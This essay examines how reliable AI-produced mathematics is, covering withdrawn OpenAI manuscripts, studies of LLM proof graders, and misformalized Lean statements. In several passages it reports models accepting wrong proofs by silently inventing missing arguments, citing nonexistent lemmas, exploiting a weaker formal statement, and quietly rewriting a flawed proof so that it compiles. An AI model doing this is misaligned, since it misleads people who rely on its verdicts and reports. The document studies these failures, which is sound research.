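A much larger set of unread proofs appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An internal AI model produced the results, and the release included Lean proofs of many of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) recounts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

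OpenAI also revised 14 others. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists patched proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation. Although the changes were a mixture, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe them as repairs and call that normal for research at the frontier.

Three papers failed because of one error, which two of them took from a faulty source. If every paper has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error of its own, a paper that stands alone has a 95% chance of being sound, but one that needs the results of two others has only a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance. Failures also cluster. If ten papers rely on an eleventh, there is the same 5% chance that an error in the eleventh undermines all ten, however careful their own arguments are.

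Papers in the release often rely on one another. Leech and colleagues report that the release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new papers in the release. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed either. Four papers cite the release's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but that result has a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI has replicated.

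Withdrawals count only the errors that people have found, so three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts do not show that 0.4% of the manuscripts are wrong. Nobody has published how many of them anyone had read closely. If careful readers had got through 20 when the error came to light, three bad ones would be 15% of those read; if they had got through 700, the figure would be 0.4%. Adding the 14 revisions makes the figure harder to interpret, since some of them corrected no mathematical error. More than five weeks after the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still counted three withdrawals, but this is little reassurance without knowing how much checking had gone on in the meantime.

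None of the three withdrawn papers had been formalized. That is what one would expect if formal checking catches sign errors, but it is weak evidence for it. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. A single error placed at random would therefore have had about a 55% chance of starting in a paper without any. (Whether the Lean files state the right theorems is a separate question.)

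### An error that formalization exposed

Formalization exposed an error in physics that had gone unnoticed for twenty years. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006), a widely cited paper, gave conditions for the stability of an extended theory of the Higgs field. The theory is stable if its potential, a formula for the energy of the fields, never falls below some fixed number. Tooby-Smith chose the paper as an easy one to translate into Lean and expected it to be correct, but found that its stability theorem was false (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

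Tooby-Smith's counterexample is short enough to check by hand. With some of the letters renamed, the potential is

V = ry + r²(1 − x)²

where r is zero or positive and measures the overall size of the fields, and (x, y) is any point in a disc of radius 1 that describes how the two fields are arranged relative to each other. The 2006 condition requires that at every point the coefficient of r² is positive, or else that it is zero and the coefficient of r is not negative. The coefficient (1 − x)² is zero only when x = 1, and the only point of the disc with x = 1 has y = 0. So the condition holds.

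For any fixed point with y below zero, the lowest value of V as r varies is −y²/(4(1 − x)²). At points on the edge of the disc, moving towards (1, 0) from below, this gives:

| Angle from (1, 0) | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|
| 90° | −0.25 |
| 10° | −32.7 |
| 1° | −3,283 |

Every arrangement of the fields has its own lower bound, but no number is a lower bound for all of them, so the potential is unstable. Mistaking these separate bounds for a common one is like confusing "every number has a larger one" with "one number is larger than all others". The correct condition, which Tooby-Smith proved in Lean, uses a single constant for all arrangements. In this example, it requires a number c such that y² ≤ 4c(1 − x)² whenever y is negative, and the table shows that no such c exists.

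The 2006 condition is still necessary for stability but not sufficient, and it fails only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists look only at the highest-order part of the potential, where the error does not apply, and Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work.

The error is more worrying because this was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalize, and doubts about its correctness were not the reason for choosing it. Tooby-Smith suggests that there may be many more such errors, which seems plausible, but a handful of papers is far too few to estimate how many.

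### Whether a proof with gaps gives knowledge

A sceptic could use these cases to argue that mathematicians know much less than they think, because a proof gives knowledge only if every step follows, and nobody has checked every step of a typical informal proof. Kempe's readers presumably felt much as the readers of a correct proof do. The sceptic could add that if a fully written-out proof has 10,000 steps, and each is 99.9% likely to be right independently of the others, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 22,000.

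In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), Don Fallis argues that gaps in proofs are not always mistakes. He distinguishes three situations that can look alike on the page: the author has a complete argument in mind but prints only part of it, the argument in the author's mind is invalid, or the author has never worked through some of the steps. In the third case, sometimes no other mathematician has either. Fallis argues that mathematicians knowingly accept some proofs with steps that nobody has worked through. He concludes that mathematicians who reject probabilistic evidence for a theorem on the grounds that it leaves something unchecked should, by the same standard, reject many accepted proofs too.

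This shows that mathematicians do not use the sceptic's standard, though perhaps they should. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (Silvia De Toffoli, 2021) gives a reason why they need not. De Toffoli calls an argument a "simil-proof" if people can share it, if it broadly meets the standards of the mathematicians it addresses, and if some who have checked its parts accept it as a proof. She holds that a simil-proof can justify belief even if it contains an error nobody has noticed, because the main function of justification in mathematics is to let the community find and correct its mistakes.

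On this account, mathematicians in the 1880s could be justified in believing the four-colour theorem, which is true. It would still be odd to say that they knew it, because their reason for believing it contained a fatal error. De Toffoli therefore replies to the sceptic that justification doesn't require certainty. The account also requires authors to present their arguments so that others can find what is wrong with them. Kempe did so, and Heawood was able to identify the exact step that failed.

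In *Reliability of Mathematical Inference*, Jeremy Avigad (2021) keeps the usual standard, under which an informal proof is correct only if a corresponding formal proof exists, and asks how people manage to meet it when one bad step ruins a formal proof. His answer is that they divide arguments into parts with clear statements, try claims on examples, draw pictures, look for analogies, and reach the same result in different ways, rather than working through thousands of independent steps. A small slip usually conflicts with something else they know, and a good reader can often repair it because the idea of the proof determines what the line should have been.

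These habits make a proof more likely to be correct but don't guarantee it, and they can't help when a faulty idea passes every check a reader tries. They also take time. Mathematicians have proved Euclid's theorem in many ways and used it constantly for more than two thousand years. OpenAI's three withdrawn papers had been public for less than a day, and two of them used a construction from the third that hardly anyone had yet had reason to examine.

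## How well AI models find errors in written proofs

AI models now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so people often use another model to check the proofs. The second model can check a proof in minutes and repeat the check any number of times, but it may miss the same error every time.

### How a model grades a proof

In the simplest setup, the model gets the problem, the proof and an instruction to decide whether the proof is correct. It writes an analysis and then a verdict. People can also give it a reference solution, which is a proof they already trust, or a rubric that assigns points to each part of the argument.

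*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives such a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A proof gets 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that a certain polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct. If that last part is flawed, the proof can get at most 5 out of 7. A 5 is a good mark in a competition, but it means that the proof is wrong as it stands.

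The model can also judge each step separately and accept the proof only if every step passes. Or it can grade the proof several times and take a majority vote or the median mark.

Ma and colleagues compared several of these methods on 435 proofs of 145 competition problems. Three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had written the proofs, and experts had marked them from 0 to 7. With o3 as the grader, the results were:

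| What o3 was given | Average error, in marks | Within one mark of the experts | Average excess over the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

Without any extra material, o3 overmarked the worst proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 marks an average of 1.7 too many. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Five runs were only slightly more accurate than one, which suggests that the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues call the combination in the last row ProofGrader.

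Even a unanimous vote can be unreliable. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches of these proofs. In 12 batches, the unanimous verdicts disagreed with the human ones too often, and the team discarded those batches. In the other 18, the unanimous verdicts matched the human ones 94.3% of the time on average.

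### How reliable the experts' marks are

All these figures are based on the assumption that the experts' marks are correct. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs in Ma and colleagues' collection. Before discussing their differences, these experts were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader's 77.7% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks.

o3 agreed with the experts partly because both used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. It agreed with them less when it used a different scheme.

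*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes two further problems with a larger collection, the Open Proof Corpus. The corpus's human verdicts are only about 90.4% accurate, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B already matches them 87.7% of the time. When a strong model disagrees with one of these verdicts, the verdict may well be wrong.

The collection also contains accidental clues to whether a proof is correct. The team wrote a rule that rejects every proof of a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often get geometry wrong and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A high score on this collection can therefore depend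 heavily on style.

### Seven wrong proofs accepted out of 48

In November 2025 the same team reported on an attempt to have GPT-5 do their grading. They collected 24 candidate proofs for each of two hard problems, numbers 5 and 6 from USAMO 2025. GPT-OSS, a much weaker model than GPT-5, wrote all 48, and every one contained a critical error. GPT-5, set to reason at length, accepted 7 of them, a false-pass rate of 14.6%.

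GPT-5 still accepted flawed proofs when the prompt included a reference solution, and when the verdict was decided by a majority vote of five. If each acceptance had been an independent error with a probability of 14.6%, a majority of five would have accepted only about 2.5% of the 48 flawed proofs, or roughly one. GPT-5 must have repeated the same mistakes on particular proofs.

The rate is uncertain. If the 48 proofs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 27%, but they cover only two problems. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

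This result is compatible with the accuracy of over 90% that leading models reach on ProofBench, a collection by Ma and colleagues, although the team contrasts the two. Fewer than 30% of the proofs in ProofBench earned 6 or 7 marks, which the team counted as correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right more than 70% of the time. If exactly 30% were correct, a grader that accepted all of those and 14.6% of the wrong ones would be about 90% accurate. False passes matter most when correct proofs are rare, as they were here.

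### Fatal errors marked as small gaps

ProofGrader gave too much credit to 10.8% of proofs and too little to 12.2%, which would be 47 and 53 proofs if the percentages refer to the full set of 435. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs where its marks differed most from the experts'.

The grader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the marking scheme's layout or used impressive techniques, even when their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as missing explanations. For example, a grader might see a faulty adaptation of Euclid's argument to primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, and take off a mark because the proof doesn't explain why the new prime has that form, even though no explanation could fix the proof.

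When ProofGrader gave too little credit, it had usually deducted points for an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or required justification for trivial steps.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how models accept wrong proofs. Sometimes the model repeats the flawed reasoning in its own analysis and approves it. In other cases it invents the missing argument without reporting the gap. Human readers also fill in missing steps, so they too risk crediting the author with reasoning they supplied themselves.

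### Smaller models and better prompts

Naik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether checking proofs requires the strongest models. In April 2026 they compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on competition proofs, giving the models no reference solutions or marking schemes. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so a grader that rejects everything scores 50% however many of the proofs are wrong.

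The scores ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap between the small and large models came from false passes, in which a model accepts a wrong proof. (Naik and colleagues call these "false negatives" because they think of the grader as a detector of errors.) On average, the small models' false-pass rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the false-failure rates differed by 1.1 points. The small models also changed their verdicts more often when they graded the same proof three times.

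The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A strict prompt demanding a step-by-step check brought the false-pass rate close to zero for most models, but they rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* had reported the same trade-off in a small Qwen3 model. With a lenient prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a strict prompt, 58% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

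Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would expose specific kinds of error. Together, the 12 prompts it found led GPT-OSS-120B to identify 137 of 140 known errors. With the strictest prompt alone, the model identified only 108. One prompt made use of the tendency to repair errors silently by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repairs. However, GPT-5 Mini had labelled the 140 errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels.

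The final version of the grader runs 12 checks, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof that passes at least eight of them, because requiring a proof to satisfy every prompt would reject too many correct ones. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large models. The variety of prompts probably explains why this vote helped when GPT-5's did not, since five runs of one prompt tend to miss the same errors.

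Training can also help. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 20,000 labelled proofs, and its accuracy on 238 test proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

### Errors that people planted

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on proofs with planted errors. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted mistakes designed to lose a chosen number of marks, such as a logical gap or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. Two experts marked each of the 48 resulting solutions, which are unrelated to the 48 that GPT-5 had judged.

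One study compared the grades that 20 AI models and two experts gave to written proofs. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. The study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large differences count more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70, even when it had the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53.

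Most of the models gave too many marks. With the full materials, GPT-5 gave 0.96 too many on average and the much older GPT-4o gave 3.06 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning gave 0.6 too few. These results don't show what share of the planted errors each model found, since a grader can find an error but deduct the wrong number of marks.

Ospanov and colleagues had the model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the arguments, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new theorem.

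### Research-level proofs

First Proof is a set of ten questions that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose answers had never been public. Most of the AI answers were wrong, and the mathematicians who had set the questions wrote up what went wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sort the failures into four kinds:

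- The model cites a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- It presents a false or unproved claim as a standard result.
- It solves an easier problem than the one in the question.
- It gets each local step right but never checks that the pieces fit together, much as Kempe never checked that two colour swaps could both be made.

One question was whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both give probability zero to the same events. The two are not equivalent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded that they are. It started from a false claim, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there. Checking its citations would not have exposed the error, because it cited nothing for this claim.

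Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated eight proofs with this model, and all eight relied on at least one unsupported claim. They searched automatically for phrases such as "well-known" and had another model judge the surrounding sentences. This caught the problem in four proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula, without comment, in a setting where it doesn't apply. Eight proofs by a fairly weak model are enough to illustrate these failures but not to measure how common they are.

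*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) tested graders on 21 proofs from First Proof, 11 of which experts had judged valid and 10 invalid. GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, accepted an average of 2.33 of the 10 invalid proofs. Those it accepted presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, in areas where the model's knowledge was weak.

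In Sun's alternative, the model rewrites each step in more detail and records whether each fact comes from the proof, the literature or elementary background knowledge. A step passes if the expanded argument is complete and each outside result has a proof or a precise citation. To reject a step as flawed, the model must identify a specific error. A step that the model can neither pass nor reject stays open, and the model rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

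This method accepted none of the 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 relied on a convention that experts take for granted, that certain groups can be written as groups of matrices. Without that convention, the model couldn't complete the step. A rejection may therefore mean only that the model couldn't complete a valid step. Sun also chose these proofs deliberately, and even in a random sample, no false passes in 10 would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the false-pass rate.

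In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas that a model grader had accepted. They judged 67% to 83% of the proofs correct, depending on the model, so 17% to 33% of the accepted proofs were wrong. This differs from a false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong proofs that a grader accepts.

### Translating single steps into Lean

A whole research proof can be very hard to translate into Lean, but a single step may be manageable. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean in this way to find the first wrong step of a written proof:

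1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each step is. The system selects the earliest suspicious step and a few of the steps before it.
3. The model writes down what each selected step has to establish and translates that into Lean. Purely numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
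4. The model scores how well the Lean statement matches the original claim. If the score is too low, it revises the translation.
5. A proof-search program tries to prove the statement, or to refute it if the step looks wrong. If it runs out of time, or the translation never matches well enough, the result is inconclusive.
6. The system combines the results and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such evidence, the model makes a final judgement.

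Wang and colleagues designed the system around two mismatches. The first is that Lean can prove a statement by a different method from the one in the written proof. Suppose a proof "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s. Lean can easily prove that 16/64 = 1/4 by a valid method, but this doesn't show that crossing out the 6s is valid. Splitting the proof into smaller steps reduces the risk of missing such an error, because it leaves a prover less room to bypass it.

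The other mismatch is in meaning. If a step claims that x² is at least x for every real number, and the translation makes x a whole number, Lean can prove the translated statement although the original is false. The system guards against this with the score

S = √(P × C) × H

where P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C how well it preserves the conclusion, and H how well the statement as a whole matches. All three run from 0 to 1. If a translation keeps one of two equally important assumptions and everything else is perfect, P is 0.5 and S is about 0.71. But a language model assigns these scores, so the formal evidence still depends on a model's reading of ordinary language.

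Wang and colleagues tested the system on proofs of 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. An exact answer means accepting a correct proof or naming the first wrong step of an incorrect one:

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Correct verdict on the proof | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 88.29% | 72.29% |
| Full system | 93.71% | 81.43% |
| Looser check on meaning | 86.29% | 70.86% |
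| No splitting into small steps | 72.29% | 60.86% |

With a looser check on meaning, the system did worse than GPT-5.4 did without Lean, because proofs of the wrong statements misled it. On 200 university-level problems, the full system raised the share of exact answers from 75% to 84.5%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the test proofs, and newer models' errors may be harder to find.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

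A planted error usually sits in an otherwise correct proof, so it may clash with the lines around it. Who planted the error affects how hard it is to spot. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors, and the graders' agreement score was on average 0.07 lower on the human-planted set. Yang and colleagues hid key steps of reference proofs and had models fill them in. The resulting errors were harder to notice than those in proofs the models wrote from scratch.

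If a model believed a false lemma when it wrote a proof, it will probably still believe it when it grades the proof. Lu, Teehan and colleagues had already found that models that are better at solving problems accept a larger share of the wrong answers from their own model family. In Ma and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs an average of 1.42 marks too many, compared with 0.45 too many for DeepSeek-R1's proofs, and it gave o3's proofs slightly too few. But the other two graders were also too generous to Gemini's proofs, so some of the excess may be due to how those proofs were written. By contrast, o3 gave its own proofs 0.37 marks too few.

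Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple logical notation and separately asked them whether individual inferences were valid. Models often used an inference in a proof that they rejected when they saw it by itself, so some of their errors don't come from misjudging which inferences are valid. A model that rechecks its own proof one step at a time, without the surrounding argument, may therefore catch errors that it would miss by rereading the whole proof.

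Selection can make the remaining errors harder to find. If a system writes hundreds of proofs and keeps those a grader rates highest, any wrong proofs left will tend to contain errors that the grader misses. The candidates that GPT-5 judged came from experiments with such methods, in which GPT-OSS chose among its own proofs. That may be why GPT-5, a much stronger model, still accepted seven of the candidates. Planted errors have not been filtered this way, so a grader that catches nearly all of them could do much worse on proofs that a similar grader has already approved.

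## Machine-checked proofs that state the wrong theorem

A language model grading a written proof may miss a bad step, but Lean's kernel won't unless it has a bug or someone has added an axiom. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and people regularly find mistakes when they do.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, gives an example of a statement in Lean. With the variables renamed, it reads:

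```
∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 corrects the statement.

Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake could never lead Lean to accept a "proof of Fermat's Last Theorem". But Lean would accept a very short proof that the misstated theorem is false, and someone might announce that as a disproof of the real theorem.

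### Subtraction, division and default values

Other mistakes make it possible to prove a claim that looks false. Many arise because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, assigns default values where ordinary mathematics leaves an operation undefined. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and 3/2 is 1. In its real numbers, 1/0 is 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a proof that takes x = 0.

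Default values can even reverse the answer to a problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, discuss a problem about two sets. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The formal version uses natural-number subtraction, which changes N:

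| b | b² − 4b + 5 | Value in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of M and also the number 1, so the right answer is that M is a proper subset of N. In Lean, N starts at 5 and lacks the number 2, so N is a proper subset of M. The intended theorem is therefore unprovable, and Lean would accept a proof of its opposite.

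### Six kinds of mistranslation

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which includes 1,642 open problems. It calls a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one a misformalization. Contributors have fixed 291 of them. In 252 cases, the informal statement was clear and the translation was wrong:

- Syntactic errors (9 cases) come from the way Lean reads symbols. One problem asks whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite. Because of a misplaced bracket, Lean took the upper limit of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead.
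- Semantic errors (103) come from the way Lean represents mathematical objects. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial qualified.
- Misrepresentations (140) change the content, for example by dropping a condition or changing the order of the quantifiers. One problem asks whether graphs with a certain property exist. The formal version fixed the set of vertices first, so it asked for such a graph on every set of vertices.

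In another 23 cases, the informal statement relied on an unstated convention. One problem is to determine whether two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and N must contain a pair, one number from each set, whose sum is composite. Specialists understand that N is meant to be large, but the formal version allowed N = 1, where both sets can be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

In the last 16 cases, the source itself was wrong:

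- Reporting errors (15) creep in as people repeat a problem. A 1968 paper by Erdős and Hajnal asked for a graph in which certain subgraphs need *at most* a certain infinite number of colours. Erdős left out "at most" in 1969, and the changed problem turned out to have trivial solutions.
- The one mathematical error was in a problem that asks for numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by some margin. Taking b = n makes the two expressions equal, so any large enough a works. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b, without which the question is trivial.

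### How common the mistakes are

A count of repaired statements doesn't show how many bad ones remain. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from an early version of the collection, excluding open problems. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements, which the paper treats as a minimum. Of these, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove.

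The other three were weaker than they should have been, and only these could lead to a false pass. Three in 100 is a small number to generalise from, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched much more widely, in five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division or a subtraction of natural numbers. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the denominator is never zero and reports the statement if it can't. Other programs look for counterexamples or for hypotheses that contradict one another.

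They ran the programs on 13 versions of the five collections, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but for 398 the program also produced a Lean-checkable proof of the fault. Of these, 199 come from a single collection, ProverBench, and are unrelated to mistranslation. The ProverBench files declared statements as axioms, so a prover could "prove" a statement by citing it.

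Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading these totals as error rates, since many of the 13 versions contain the same problems and one problem can set off several warnings. A cleaner figure comes from the largest collection, FormalMath, which has 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The true share of bad statements is probably higher, because pattern-matching programs can't detect when a translator has left out part of a question.

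The formal version of one competition problem had contradictory hypotheses, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. The formal version said that no natural number smaller than N is a period. But 0 always counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could find six kinds of mistakes of meaning in 92 problems whose faults the researchers already knew. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Its reports could help decide what a person should read first, but they are far too unreliable to settle a disagreement about whether a particular statement is faithful.

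People can also disagree about what a statement means after Lean has accepted a proof of it. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a version weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says only that the formal statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not need. Both accounts can be right if the informal version the formalizers worked from was already too weak, but Lean can't check whether it was.

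### Papers that come with Lean code

In November 2026 Buzzard examined what the Lean files in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers prove. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some of the files prove only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were incomplete.

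For example, Paper 194 in the release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, without restrictions on dimension or characteristic. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result, but it isn't the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests that the code accompanying the release's document on the homotopy hypothesis is another such case.

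The 38 main theorems may all be true. But a reader who assumes that Lean has checked the main theorem whenever Lean code is included will be wrong about one time in eight.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December 2026, has a similar gap between the papers and the code, although here Lean did check the central claim. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, so one exceptional sphere is enough to prove it. The six papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but OpenAI's release note states that the Lean theorem does not cover that result.

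Buzzard recommends four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The second is whether the code compiles, which can be surprisingly hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For many papers in the OpenAI release, nobody had yet checked all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

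### When a proof is evidence for its own definitions

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the formal and informal statements easily if the formal one uses familiar definitions. But recent results often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. It lists the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He argues that the success of Axiom's system in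 proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

A machine-checked proof of a deep theorem is evidence that its definitions are correct, because the theorem depends on so many details that most accidental changes to the definitions would make it false. Suppose a typing error in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made it describe some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group, but it would be missing from the classification's list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and could not be proved.

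A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence that the definitions are right when wrong definitions would have been more likely to block it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the definitions are right, and that an AI system proves the correct statement half the time. If it would succeed with only 2% of wrong definitions, a proof raises the probability that the definitions are right to 99%. If it would succeed just as often with wrong definitions as with right ones, the probability stays at 80%.

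Some mistakes would not block the proof. If the list contained an extra group, it would still be true that every finite simple group is on it. If someone defined one of the families so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would cover fewer groups. To detect such mistakes, someone could prove separately that every group on the list is finite and simple, and that particular well-known groups count as simple.

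A proof is also weaker evidence when the same system writes both the definitions and the proof, and can keep changing the definitions until the proof works. Using a statement that someone else wrote beforehand avoids this problem. For example, the collection in *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when its counterexample appeared, and people proved in Lean that the counterexample refutes that statement. OpenAI's Lean theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations also uses a statement from the collection, with changes only to notation and similar details.

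### A true theorem with a wrong written proof

Even a perfectly faithful statement leaves open whether the accompanying written proof is right, because the formal proof may use a different argument. In Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, the simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the first factor is a square and the second is non-negative whenever x is at least −1.

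They gave the wrong proof to a ChatGPT model and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true but the written proof is wrong, so citing the Lean proof in defence of the written one would be a mistake. The model probably did what most users would want by producing code that compiles, but it removed the error that a reader might have been looking for.

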